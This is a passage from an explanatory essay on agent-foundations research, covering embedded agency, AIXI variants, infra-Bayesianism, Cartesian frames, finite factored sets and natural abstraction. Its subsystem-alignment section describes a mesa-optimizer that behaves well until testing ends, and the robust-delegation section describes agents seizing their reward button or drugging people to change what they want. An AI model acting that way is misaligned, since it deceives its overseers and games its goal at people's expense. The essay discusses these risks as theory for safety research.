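Including the agent in the world also creates paradoxes. For example, no map of an unfinished road can be accurate if the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road to contradict it. Reflective oracles avoid such contradictions by randomizing, but they assume unlimited computing power. Emmy might instead know the exact laws of her world but be unable to work out what they imply. Logical induction addresses this kind of uncertainty.

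A small agent also needs high-level models, which describe tables and chairs instead of atoms. It has to move between levels that don't quite match. It may also face an ontological crisis, in which a better model does not contain the things the agent cares about. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models. Later work on abstraction began largely from this part of the problem.

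### Testing AIXI inside its world

Critics had often said that AIXI would fail as an embedded agent, but mostly without proof. Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove it. Ordinary AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside and predicts only the observations and rewards it receives in return. The most direct way to embed it is to make it predict its actions along with its observations and rewards, all as the product of a single set of rules. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI.

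None of Joint AIXI's hypotheses can carry out the calculation that produces its actions, so realizability fails. Wyeth and Hutter couldn't find useful guarantees about those actions, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. In their very simple test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward.

For some series of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. Its probability for the correct next reward keeps dropping below 1 by at least some fixed amount, and its probability for the whole series of correct rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI has the rule among its hypotheses, so its probability for the same series of rewards stays above some fixed positive number.

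The failure depends on the fact that joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them to add up to one, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open. They confirmed the critics' claim only for actions chosen by an adversary, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever take those damaging actions when choosing its own.

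A reflective oracle removes the difficulty, because the agent's own behaviour is then among its hypotheses. Wyeth (2025) combined the oracle with joint prediction in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* and studied what an agent gains by predicting its own actions. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site, and radiation in one room flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it would keep returning to the room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its actions can learn that its plans fail there.

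This ability can also keep an agent from taking the best action. Imagine an excellent swimmer who wants to reach the next island but would rather stay put than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim. But a swimmer who treats its own future actions as uncertain may fear that it will let itself sink, and so may never jump in and learn that it would have swum. Such an agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself behaves almost optimally, but later marked the proof as broken.

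The agent never divides by zero because it gives every possible finite history a nonzero probability. Wyeth leaves open what happens when the probability of an action gets very close to zero. He also thinks MIRI set an extremely high standard. A full theory of agents with limited computing power would have to describe agents that run efficiently, and that would come close to solving AI.

### Infra-Bayesianism

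Joint AIXI loses to the adversary because each of its hypotheses has to assign probabilities to actions as well as rewards. A hypothesis that covered only the rule "the reward equals the action" would avoid the problem. Infra-Bayesianism allows such partial hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in a series of posts that began in August 2020.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. The set for "the reward equals the action" contains every distribution in which that is so, whatever else is true in it. The agent judges each policy π by its worst case within the set *H* and chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

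$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in H}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$$

where *U* is utility and μ ranges over the distributions in the set. Kosoy and Appel call the imagined opponent who picks μ Murphy, after Murphy's law.

Suppose Emmy can bet on one of two lamps. The first follows a rule she understands and is sure to be on, so a bet on it pays $6. The second depends on machinery too complicated for her to model, and a bet on it pays $10 if the lamp is on. If her set allows any probability for the second lamp, the worst-case expected payoff of that bet is $0, so she bets on the first. If she learns that the second lamp is on at least 70% of the time, the worst-case expected payoff rises to $7 and she switches.

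Realizability now requires only that the true world belong to one of the sets, so Emmy can satisfy it without describing the machinery behind the second lamp, or even most of her world. The guarantee is weaker, however. If she can learn which set is right, she can expect to do at least as well as the worst case in that set, but if the set is very broad, this may guarantee almost nothing.

If the agent updated such beliefs by applying Bayes's rule to each distribution separately and then looking for the new worst case, it might abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach a number to each distribution to represent the value the agent would have got in the cases its observations have ruled out. The worst-case calculation still includes those cases, so the agent keeps to its plan, much as an updateless agent does.

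Kosoy and Appel also adapted the method to predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that simply plans for the worst case would allow for the possibility that it takes only the closed box and the predictor has wrongly left it empty. Kosoy and Appel stipulate that the agent gets unlimited reward in any world where it contradicts a prediction. Murphy picks the worst world for the agent, so he never picks one of these. The agent therefore compares taking a full closed box with taking the open box and an empty closed one, and it takes only the closed box.

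Kosoy has since developed parts of the theory as mainstream learning theory. A 2025 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* studies the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In Kosoy's version, each machine has a fixed set of distributions, and on every round an opponent chooses one from the set of the machine being played. The player starts with only a class of hypotheses about these sets and has to learn about them by playing. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which cites this work, examines how much computation robust methods for such problems need. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning, with the result given in its title.

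Wyeth now finds infra-Bayesianism more promising because it aims at algorithms with provably good properties. But he doubts it will be easy to show that such an algorithm is a good model of a superintelligence, which could have improved on the design in ways its makers did not think of.

### Robust delegation

Alexei never changes, so he can count on himself to carry out his plans, but Emmy has to treat whoever carries out her plans tomorrow as another part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant therefore treat staying the same over time and building a trustworthy successor as the same problem. The tiling results dealt with how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, but the problem also includes how an agent can pass on a goal it can't fully state.

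Updateless decision theory makes this harder. An agent with 10 possible actions and 6 possible observations has a million (10⁶) possible policies, each of which assigns an action to every observation. The theory requires the agent's earliest self, which knows the least, to choose among them.

When people can't state a goal exactly, they use a proxy for it, and proxies tend to fail once somebody optimizes them. This is Goodhart's law. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways it happens:

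- *Regressional*: the proxy is only loosely related to the goal. A basketball coach who picks the tallest players will find that they are less good than their height suggested.
- *Extremal*: strong optimization reaches unusual cases, in which the proxy and the goal no longer go together.
- *Causal*: the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- *Adversarial*: another agent manipulates the proxy for its own ends.

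A Bayesian can correct for the first kind by allowing for noise in the proxy, but the correction is reliable only if realizability holds. That assumption is harder to defend for the extremal kind, because the agent searches for whatever looks best according to its own beliefs, which may be mistaken.

One partial remedy is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It needs a trusted source of actions for which the proxy overestimates the true value by at most *c* on average. Instead of taking the action the proxy ranks highest, the quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *f*. Even if all the error is concentrated in that fraction, the expected overestimate is at most *c*/*f*. If *c* is 1 cent and *f* is 1%, the bound is $1. However, nobody knows where to get the trusted source, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build another quantilizer.

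Having the successor learn its goal from feedback is risky, because an agent that wants a reward button pressed will try to take control of the button. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent instead score its plans by its current standard of value. A plan to tamper with that standard would then get a low score, because the agent would still be using the current standard to judge it. But if the standard is whatever people want, the agent might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug. In both cases, the agent finds it easier to change what defines its goal than to achieve what its designers intended.

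### Subsystem alignment

The last problem is that Emmy is made of parts, which may work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable, it may do better by deceiving the first than by achieving anything.

Designers might avoid this in parts they build themselves. But people often solve hard problems by searching a huge space of programs for one that works, and the program they find may itself be searching for something. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the base optimizer and the program it finds a mesa-optimizer. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things and sometimes deliberately avoid reproducing.

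A mesa-optimizer survives the search if it does well on the cases the search examines. A clever one might realize this and behave well until the tests are over. Testing can't reliably rule this out. As a simplified example, suppose we want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe, but we can only watch the output and can't understand the code.

1. Among all programs of length *L*, some print 1s for a very long time and then a 0. Let *B*(*L*) be the longest such delay.
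2. To be sure that a program of length *L* is safe, we would have to watch it print *B*(*L*) 1s.
3. *B*(*L*) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.
4. Averaging over programs doesn't help. There are exponentially many programs of length *L*, but *B*(*L*) divided by an exponential still grows faster than any computable function.

Fast programs aren't much safer, since a slightly longer program can greatly delay the 0. The example assumes that nobody can read the code, and Demski and Garrabrant say the problem would be easy if we could read it. How far the example applies to real systems therefore depends on how well people can inspect the programs their searches find.

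### How the text came about, and what it kept from 2014

Garrabrant recalled in 2021 that he had started with the topics MIRI was already working on, mostly from Fallenstein's years, and tried to explain why someone would care about them. He thought he was describing a pattern that had produced those topics. He believed that his draft had not mentioned AI until it was edited. Wentworth replied that a direct search for a general theory would have started from all kinds of agent-like systems, not from MIRI's list.

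After the text's release, Demski and Garrabrant added a section on self-reference, covering the liar paradox, the grain of truth problem and reflective oracles, and expanded the discussion of logical uncertainty. A version for academic readers followed in early 2019, and in August 2020 they substantially updated every version. Demski wrote most of the 2020 additions, including fuller treatments of forced exploration and quantilizers and a new section on programs that behave well only during testing.

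The table compares the technical problems in the 2014 agenda with their places in the later text.

| Problem in the 2014 agenda | Place in *Embedded Agency* | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of counterfactuals | Decision theory | Renamed "action counterfactuals" |
| Logical counterfactuals | Decision theory | Kept |
| Naturalized induction (learning about a world that contains the learner) | Embedded world-models | Kept |
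| Ontology identification (finding the things a goal refers to in a model of the world) | Embedded world-models | Recast as "ontological crises" |
| Impossible possibilities; logical priors | Embedded world-models | Merged under "logical uncertainty" |
| Multi-level world-models | Embedded world-models | Kept, but moved from value specification |
| Vingean reflection; the Löbian obstacle | Robust delegation | Kept |
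| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | Robust delegation | Kept, but moved from error tolerance |
| Operator modelling; ambiguity identification | Robust delegation | Absorbed into "value learning" |
| Utility indifference; domesticity (having little impact); normative uncertainty | No heading of their own | Mostly left out |
| None | Robust delegation: Goodhart's law | New as a topic |
| None | Subsystem alignment | New |

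Most of the 2014 problems fit neatly under the new headings. This is only weak evidence that they share a common root, because Garrabrant already knew those problems when he devised the headings. Subsystem alignment is the clearest addition. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that a powerful search can find solutions its designers never imagined, such as the circuit that became a radio, but their list of problems did not include the possibility that a solution might have goals of its own. Yudkowsky had written about that danger by 2015. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, analyzed it in detail in a paper about machine learning.

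## Formal models of the boundary between agent and world

In Alexei's video game, the screen and the buttons fix the boundary between agent and world. Emmy has no such boundary. Demski and Garrabrant described the four problems this causes but didn't propose a way to draw one. Garrabrant later built two mathematical frameworks for this purpose. Cartesian frames, from 2020, allow many different boundaries within the same set of possible worlds. Finite factored sets, from 2021, start from the independent parts of the world and don't single out any of them as the agent. In both frameworks, one description of the world can be a coarser version of another, and this relation became increasingly important to the work.

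### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of possible environments, and a table showing which world results from each combination. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
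| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The definition doesn't mention inputs or outputs. Garrabrant derives substitutes for them from the table.

A fact that the agent can control takes the place of an output. An agent can *ensure* a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can *prevent* it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. It *controls* a fact if it can do both. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry by taking the umbrella, but it can't prevent this, because the sun may shine. It can't ensure that it has the umbrella exactly when it rains.

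The substitute for an input is a fact that the agent can *observe*. For any two of its options, it must have an option that gives the same result as the first whenever the fact is true, and the same result as the second whenever the fact is false. This agent can't observe rain, because neither row amounts to "take the umbrella only if it rains". If the agent can look out of the window before choosing, the table gets two more rows:

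| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take the umbrella only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The agent can now observe rain, and it also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. Garrabrant deliberately favours neither of two ways to read its options. In the first, which may seem natural, taking and leaving the umbrella are the basic options, and the new rows are policies built from them. In the second, "match the weather" and "go against the weather" are basic, and taking and leaving the umbrella are built from those.

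He proved that no agent can observe a fact that it controls. If it could, it would have an option that prevents the fact whenever the fact is true and ensures it whenever the fact is false. In any environment, the fact would then be true only if it were false.

"Observe" here means roughly "be able to base a choice on", which has some odd consequences. An agent with only one option can observe everything, because it never has to make its choice depend on anything. Suppose we add a third column for a meteor that destroys the Earth before the agent is born. The agent can observe whether the meteor strikes, even though a strike means it never exists, because it has no choice to make in that column. The agent also no longer controls whether it has an umbrella, since every row now includes the meteor.

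### Coarser descriptions

To describe the world more coarsely, we replace each entry in the table with a less detailed one and then merge any rows or columns that become identical. The next table shows the result for the agent that can't see the weather, leaving out facts that are true in every world or in none.

| What the description records | What the agent controls | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
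| Umbrella and weather | Whether it has the umbrella | Nothing |
| Umbrella only | Whether it has the umbrella | Nothing |
| Weather only | Nothing | The weather |
| Wet or dry only | Nothing, but it can ensure that it is dry | Nothing |

When the description records only the weather, both rows become "rain, sun" and merge. The agent has one option left, so it counts as observing the weather, although it has learned nothing. When the description records only whether the agent gets wet, the agent gains nothing by looking out of the window, because "take the umbrella" and "take the umbrella only if it rains" both become "dry, dry".

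Describing the world more coarsely doesn't affect whether the agent can ensure a fact, as long as the new description still includes that fact. But it can make more facts observable, because the agent's options need to agree in fewer details. So what an agent can do and know depends partly on the chosen level of description.

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) connect this to the statistician Leonard Savage's question of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description of a decision is still best in a more detailed one. Their framework gives a way to state the question precisely, but they don't answer it.

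The framework also defines two ways for one agent to be part of another. A driver who promises not to take the country road becomes a smaller agent with one fewer row. A member of a team has only its own choices as rows, and its teammates' choices move into the columns as part of the environment. The framework moves the boundary between agent and world by moving choices between rows and columns in this way. Every subagent relation combines the two steps: the larger agent gives up some options, and the smaller one is a member of the team that remains.

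The framework doesn't determine where the boundary should go in a physical system. It also has no probabilities, so it can't yet describe an agent as maximizing expected utility. In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah told readers not to expect a result that would let them find agents inside a neural network.

### The problem of time

Garrabrant acknowledges in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) that Cartesian frames mostly fail to capture time. He cared about time because decisions seem to create loops in it. The introduction to episode 9 of the AXRP podcast (2021), an interview with Garrabrant, gives the example of a chess player choosing a move. The choice depends on a guess about the opponent's reply, and the reply depends on the move, so the reply seems to come both before and after the move.

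In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant wrote that trying to rescue the concept of time from such loops had motivated much of his research for several years. He hoped to do this mainly through abstraction. The player's guess is a rough version of the reply, so the guess can come before the move and the reply after it. Stating this formally requires a theory in which one variable can be a coarser version of another, and he argued that Judea Pearl's standard theory of cause and effect could not yet handle this.

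### Finite factored sets

A variable sorts possible worlds into groups, one for each of its values. If the worlds are the 36 results of rolling two dice, the variable "first die" sorts them into six groups of six. A *factorization* is a set of variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each factor always leaves exactly one world. Each factor must have at least two values. The variables "first die" and "second die" form a factorization of the 36 worlds. A *finite factored set* is a finite set of worlds together with one factorization of it.

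A set of worlds usually has several factorizations. MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) explains that the number of worlds equals the product of the numbers of values the factors can take. Seven is prime, so a set of seven worlds has only one factorization, with a single factor. A set of four worlds has four factorizations, and a set of eight has 1,681.

Garrabrant built the theory on three definitions:

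- The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.
- Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.
- One variable is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and *strictly before* if the other's history also contains something more.

Each die's history contains only that die, while the total's history contains both dice. The dice are therefore orthogonal, and each is strictly before the total, where "before" is defined by comparing histories rather than by clock time.

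Histories are hidden, but probabilities can provide evidence about them. Garrabrant's main theorem states that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The same holds once the value of a third variable is known. In symbols, *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* exactly when all such distributions satisfy

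$$P(x \text{ and } z)\,P(y \text{ and } z) = P(x \text{ and } y \text{ and } z)\,P(z)$$

for all values *x*, *y* and *z*.

### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Suppose we have many records of pairs of bits, with these frequencies:

| First bit *X* | Second bit *Y* | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63% |
| 0 | 1 | 7% |
| 1 | 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |

The two bits usually agree, but that alone doesn't show which came first. Now let *V* be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. *V* is 1 in 10% of cases whether *X* is 0 or 1, so *X* and *V* are independent. *Y* and *V* are not. Garrabrant's proof that *X* comes first uses only the independence of *X* and *V*:

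1. Since *X* and *V* are independent, take them to be orthogonal. Their histories then have no factor in common.
2. *Y* and *V* together determine *X*, so every factor in the history of *X* is in the history of *Y* or of *V*.
3. None of these factors is in the history of *V*, so they are all in the history of *Y*.
4. By the same argument with *X* and *V* exchanged, the history of *V* is also contained in the history of *Y*. It isn't empty, because *V* varies.
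5. The history of *Y* therefore contains all of the history of *X* and something more, so *X* is strictly before *Y*.

These are the frequencies we would see if *X* were a bit sent down a noisy line, *V* showed whether the line had corrupted it, and *Y* were the bit that arrived.

The conclusion holds even if the data leave out part of what is going on, because Garrabrant's proof covers every factored set that could underlie the data, including those with more worlds than anyone can distinguish. In an example with three bits, where the third depends on the second, his model has 12 worlds but eight visible outcomes. One of its factors determines whether the third bit is 0, is 1, or copies the second.

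Step 1 is the weak point, because independence in one set of data might be a coincidence. If the sender used 0 and 1 equally often, *Y* would be independent of *V* as well. By the same argument, each bit would then be strictly before the other, which is impossible, so no factored set would fit the data.

### Comparison with Pearl's causal graphs

Pearl's method also infers the direction of cause from statistics. It represents variables as points in a graph and causes as arrows, and it uses patterns of independence to rule out graphs. Garrabrant modelled his theory on Pearl's, and many of the concepts correspond:

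| Pearl | Finite factored sets |
|---|---|
| A given collection of variables | Every variable definable on the set of worlds |
| A graph of arrows without loops | A finite factored set |
| A path of arrows from one variable to another | "Before" |
| No common ancestor | Orthogonality |
| d-separation (a rule for reading independence off the graph) | Orthogonality given a third variable |

The main disagreement is in the first row. In slides for a talk, Garrabrant called Pearl's approach "cheating" because somebody has divided the world into variables before the inference starts. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason correctly from the wrong variables.

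In the example of the two bits, Pearl's method can't tell which way the arrow points if it is given only *X* and *Y*. Given *V* as well, it finds arrows from *X* and *V* to *Y*, which agrees with Garrabrant's answer. So the advantage of factored sets here is that nobody has to think of *V* first. Giving Pearl's method every possible variable wouldn't provide the same advantage. Even four worlds have 15 variables, many of them functions of one another, and the basic method can't handle variables related in that way.

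### Observation and counterfactuals

Garrabrant also used factored sets to restate some of the problems of embedded agency. In this version, an agent observes an event if its choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, when the event doesn't happen, makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the event had happened.

In the coin-flip problem from the discussion of tiling, the agent can see that the coin has landed heads. By this definition, though, it doesn't observe that fact, because its choice of whether to pay affects how much it gets if the coin lands tails. It therefore can't safely ignore the tails case, which is also why an updateless agent pays.

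The theory also helps explain why only some counterfactual questions have clear answers. A question about a different value of *X* is clear if that value determines every factor in the history of *X*. "What if the received bit had been different?" is unclear because either the sent bit or the noise could have changed. If we care only about things that depend on the received bit and on nothing else in its history, the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer.

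Functional decision theory needs a graph of dependencies between mathematical facts, and Garrabrant had hoped to infer one from the probabilities a logical inductor assigns. He now thinks using Pearl's method for this was bound to fail, because so many of the variables determine one another. Factored sets seem closer to working but have trouble with four equally likely outcomes, such as those of two fair coin tosses. Each toss is independent of the other and of their exclusive-or, but any two of the three determine the third. Garrabrant expects such cases to be common in logical induction.

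### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and four colleagues, 2024) turned the theory into a general alternative to causal graphs. Causal graphs are standardly required to meet two conditions. The Markov condition requires that every independence the graph implies holds in the data, while faithfulness requires that the graph implies every independence that holds in the data. When some variables are functions of others, generally no graph meets both.

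For example, suppose a frost alarm goes off when the temperature is below zero, but sometimes fails. The variables are the exact temperature, whether there is frost, and whether the alarm sounds.

1. Once we know whether there is frost, the exact temperature reveals nothing more about the alarm. A faithful graph therefore has no arrow between temperature and alarm.
2. Once we know the exact temperature, we know whether there is frost, so learning about frost reveals nothing more about the alarm. A faithful graph has no arrow between frost and alarm either.
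3. The alarm now has no arrows at all. By the Markov condition it must be independent of the temperature, which is false.

A factored space can represent all three variables with two factors, the temperature and whether the alarm is working. If we know that there is frost, the alarm depends only on whether it is working, and the exact temperature depends only on the temperature factor, so the alarm and the exact temperature are orthogonal. If we know the exact temperature, frost has only one possible value and an empty history, so frost is orthogonal to the alarm. Frost is a coarse version of temperature, and the model can include both without treating either as a cause of the other.

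Garrabrant and his co-authors call two variables structurally independent when their independence follows from the factors alone, whatever the probabilities. They proved that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Their theorem generalizes a similar one about d-separation in causal graphs.

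### Where the models stop

Most of this theory covers finite sets of worlds, and the definition of history can fail for infinite ones. For example, to work out whether an endless series of coin tosses contains only finitely many heads, we can ignore any single toss and use the rest. If we define the history as the factors we always need to work out the answer, it is empty, even though the answer varies between worlds.

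LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page lists a 2021 version for countably many factors and several 2023 posts by Matthias Mayer on more general spaces. Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2025) develops the idea for families of independent random quantities on general probability spaces.

Researchers have made less progress on learning factored sets from data. Garrabrant worked out two small examples by hand but didn't know whether any algorithm could always determine which of two variables comes first, because a model can have any number of hidden worlds and he knew of no limit on how many an algorithm would need to check. He suggested searching for proofs like the one about the two bits, but it was unclear whether such a search could be fast.

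These models also don't explain which variables an agent would choose to think with. Pearl leaves that choice to the user, while factored sets allow every possible variable. With only eight possible worlds, there are already 4,140 variables, and an agent smaller than its world can keep track of only a few.

Garrabrant suggested that history could be part of the answer. In his example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a symbol is 0 or 1 and blue or green, and its number and colour are independent. The symbol could instead be described as "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Number and colour each have one factor in their histories, while the grue–bleen distinction has both, so it is more derived. In this formal sense colour is the better concept, although derived concepts are often the useful ones. The temperature of a gas, for example, depends on the motion of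 an enormous number of molecules, and it is far more useful to people than the motion of any one of them.

He also proposed a test for a good summary. Once we know the summary, we should learn nothing more from the remaining details about whatever the agent cares about. The presence of frost passes this test for someone who cares only about the alarm. Garrabrant called the proposal "very vague and rough", and it requires somebody to specify what the agent cares about. Later work on natural latents and condensation tries to answer the question of abstraction, which is whether some summaries are good for many agents regardless of what they want.

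## Natural abstraction and natural latents

Garrabrant's test for a good summary depends on what a particular agent cares about. John Wentworth hoped to find summaries that would suit almost any agent, and he thought this search should come before the rest of agent foundations. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he argued that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that solving abstraction would probably solve the others with little extra work.

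He used "abstraction" to mean throwing away information about a system while keeping the ability to predict some things about it. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, power lines and the width of the streets, but a visitor can still use it to work out how far Times Square is from the Met. An engineer who treats a group of transistors as a single logic gate ignores the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 volts, because both count as zero. Most such summaries are slightly imperfect. Noise in the wires occasionally makes a gate produce the wrong output, and some games only partly fit the category of tennis.

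### Why abstraction came first

The argument starts from the fact, which Demski and Garrabrant had stressed, that an embedded agent's model has to fit inside the world it describes. Unless that world is so regular that a short description loses nothing, the model, like a map, has to leave things out, and it is useful only if it still answers some questions reliably. So Wentworth asked which questions a given map can answer, which territories allow a small map to answer many questions, and how to translate a question about streets into a question about lines on paper. He also asked how to combine maps made for different purposes. For example, a builder deciding where to dig needs both a street map and a map of the water mains.

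He then argued that each of the other problems of embedded agency needs answers to these questions first. Counterfactuals are one example. An agent that wonders what would happen if it dropped an apple has to use its map to find out, so the answer is useful only if changing the apple on the map corresponds to changing the apple in the world. The agent must also find itself on the map, or at least find the parts of the world that its own calculations will change, which is the problem of the boundary between agent and environment.

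Self-reference arises because some maps change the territory. If Google recommends a quiet road to everyone, the road fills up. Google could make better predictions by sending drivers down several roads at random, much as players who share a reflective oracle randomize. But this treats prediction as a game, and nobody has specified what counts as winning. Wentworth expected a theory of ordinary maps to supply the answer. He treated self-improvement as a harder version of the same problem, in which an agent redesigns the process that makes its maps and has to carry its goals over from the old map to the new one. We would need to recognize map-makers inside the territory to find out whether part of an agent has goals of its own, and also to point an AI at human beings and ask it to help them get what they value.

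Demski replied in the comments that the simple case, where a map doesn't affect what it describes, might be a poor guide. In that case it is natural to think of statements as true or false, but self-reference may call for something stranger. He pointed out that reflective oracles use probability both for ignorance and for outcomes that have to be random because they depend on the prediction, and that these might be fundamentally different. He thought researchers might find the right concept from the simple case alone, but that anticipating self-reference would give them far more guidance. Wentworth was more confident that the eventual theory would look like probability. Their disagreement affects the order of research, because a theory built without self-reference may need rebuilding if self-reference changes what sort of thing a belief is.

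The programme took a more practical form in *The Plan*, which Wentworth has updated around the end of most years since 2021. The plan is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, then find a suitable goal among those concepts and redirect the AI's search towards it. Wentworth describes this as a typical plan, one of many that could work. He concentrates on abstraction because he thinks it is the bottleneck for nearly every plan with a chance of success. For example, reading the concepts inside a neural network requires knowing what sort of mathematical object a concept is.

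He also thinks this work has a source of feedback that research on tiling agents lacked. If some abstractions are natural, they should appear in ordinary physical systems, so a theorist can check the mathematics against gases, gears and circuits without waiting for an advanced AI.

### The gas and the Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty, and would soon know almost nothing about individual molecules. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, and from then on these three numbers contain everything useful for predicting the gas, whether the observer is a person, a machine or an alien. Wentworth calls this kind of summary a natural abstraction because it depends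 almost entirely on the gas rather than on the observer's mind.

He generalized the example in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), using the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let *M*₀ be the original message and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on be the later versions, each depending only on the one before. The mutual information between *M*₀ and *M*ₙ is the average number of bits someone learns about *M*₀ by hearing *M*ₙ.

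1. Passing the message on can reduce this number or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it.
2. The number can't fall below zero, so it approaches some limit.
3. Close to the limit, each step loses almost nothing. Any information that survives a very long chain must therefore pass almost perfectly through the later steps.

Suppose a message consists of two bits, and each player passes on the first correctly but flips the second 10% of the time. After ten players, the second bit matches the original about 55% of the time, and after twenty, less than 51%, which is close to chance. Small errors at every step eventually destroy the information, so over long distances information tends to be either fully preserved or lost.

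The theorem also describes what can carry information without loss. If *M*ₙ₊₁ contains exactly as much information about *M*₀ as *M*ₙ does, then for every pair of messages that can occur together,

$$P(M_0 \mid M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_{n+1})$$

The left side is a function of one message, the right side is a function of the next, and the two are always equal. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. In the party game, one such constraint might be that each message has the same length as the one before. In the gas, if the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, the constraints are that energy, volume and the number of molecules stay constant.

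Physical influences travel through whatever lies in between, so the chain can also run through space. Wentworth imagines measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away, with each layer of air transmitting information to the next. The air is cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount, so an observer can correct for the difference. Only unpredictable changes, such as those caused by small draughts, destroy information.

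The constraint only has to become exact in the limit, which leaves a loophole. Suppose we cut two pieces of string to match a first piece, with a random error of standard deviation σ in each, and throw the first piece away. We then do the same with each new piece, and so on. No single string preserves the original length, but the errors in each generation partly cancel in the average. The first generation adds a variance of σ²/2 to the average, the second adds σ²/4, and the total never exceeds σ². Even after endless copying, the average estimates the original length as well as one measurement with error σ.

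One reader of the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological". On this reader's account, the first half of the theorem amounts to keeping the probability distribution of *M*₀ given the latest message, which by definition includes everything relevant, and the second half means that we can't go on losing information forever. Neither half gives a way to discover that energy is the quantity to track in an unfamiliar system. The reader also noted that the theorem concerns predictions about one fixed source, while someone who wants to predict many distant things may need information that the theorem would let them discard. The original proof also assumed that conservation becomes exact at some point. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* restates the argument for chains of variables with finitely many values. I think the reader is largely right that the theorem picks out little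 by itself, though it did point Wentworth toward constraints that hold between distant parts of a system.

### Two conditions for a shared concept

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) starts from the idea that information reaching many distant places must be present in all of them. For example, we can work out how far a gear has turned by looking at any chunk of its metal. Once we know the rotation, we can't learn anything about how atoms vibrate in one chunk from how they vibrate in a distant one. These two properties became the two conditions in the later theory of natural latents.

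In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and his regular collaborator David Lorell state the conditions for two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The agents may explain these observables with quite different latent variables, quantities that their models posit and nobody observes directly. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued that models can agree on every prediction and still differ completely inside. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers.

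Their answer uses two properties that a latent variable Λ may have:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

A natural latent is a variable that we can learn from separate parts of a system and that makes those parts independent once we know it. Suppose a dealer tosses a coin to choose between red and black, then gives each of two players a random card of that colour from a separate pack. The colour is an exact natural latent, because we can learn it from either card, and once we know it, seeing one card gives us no more information about the other. The colour together with that day's weather would also make the cards independent, but it isn't a natural latent because we can't learn the weather from a card. In most real systems the conditions hold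 only approximately. Separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium give nearly the same estimate of its temperature, and given the temperature, their molecules are nearly independent.

The main theorem says that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable.

1. By redundancy, Λ′ is a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂.
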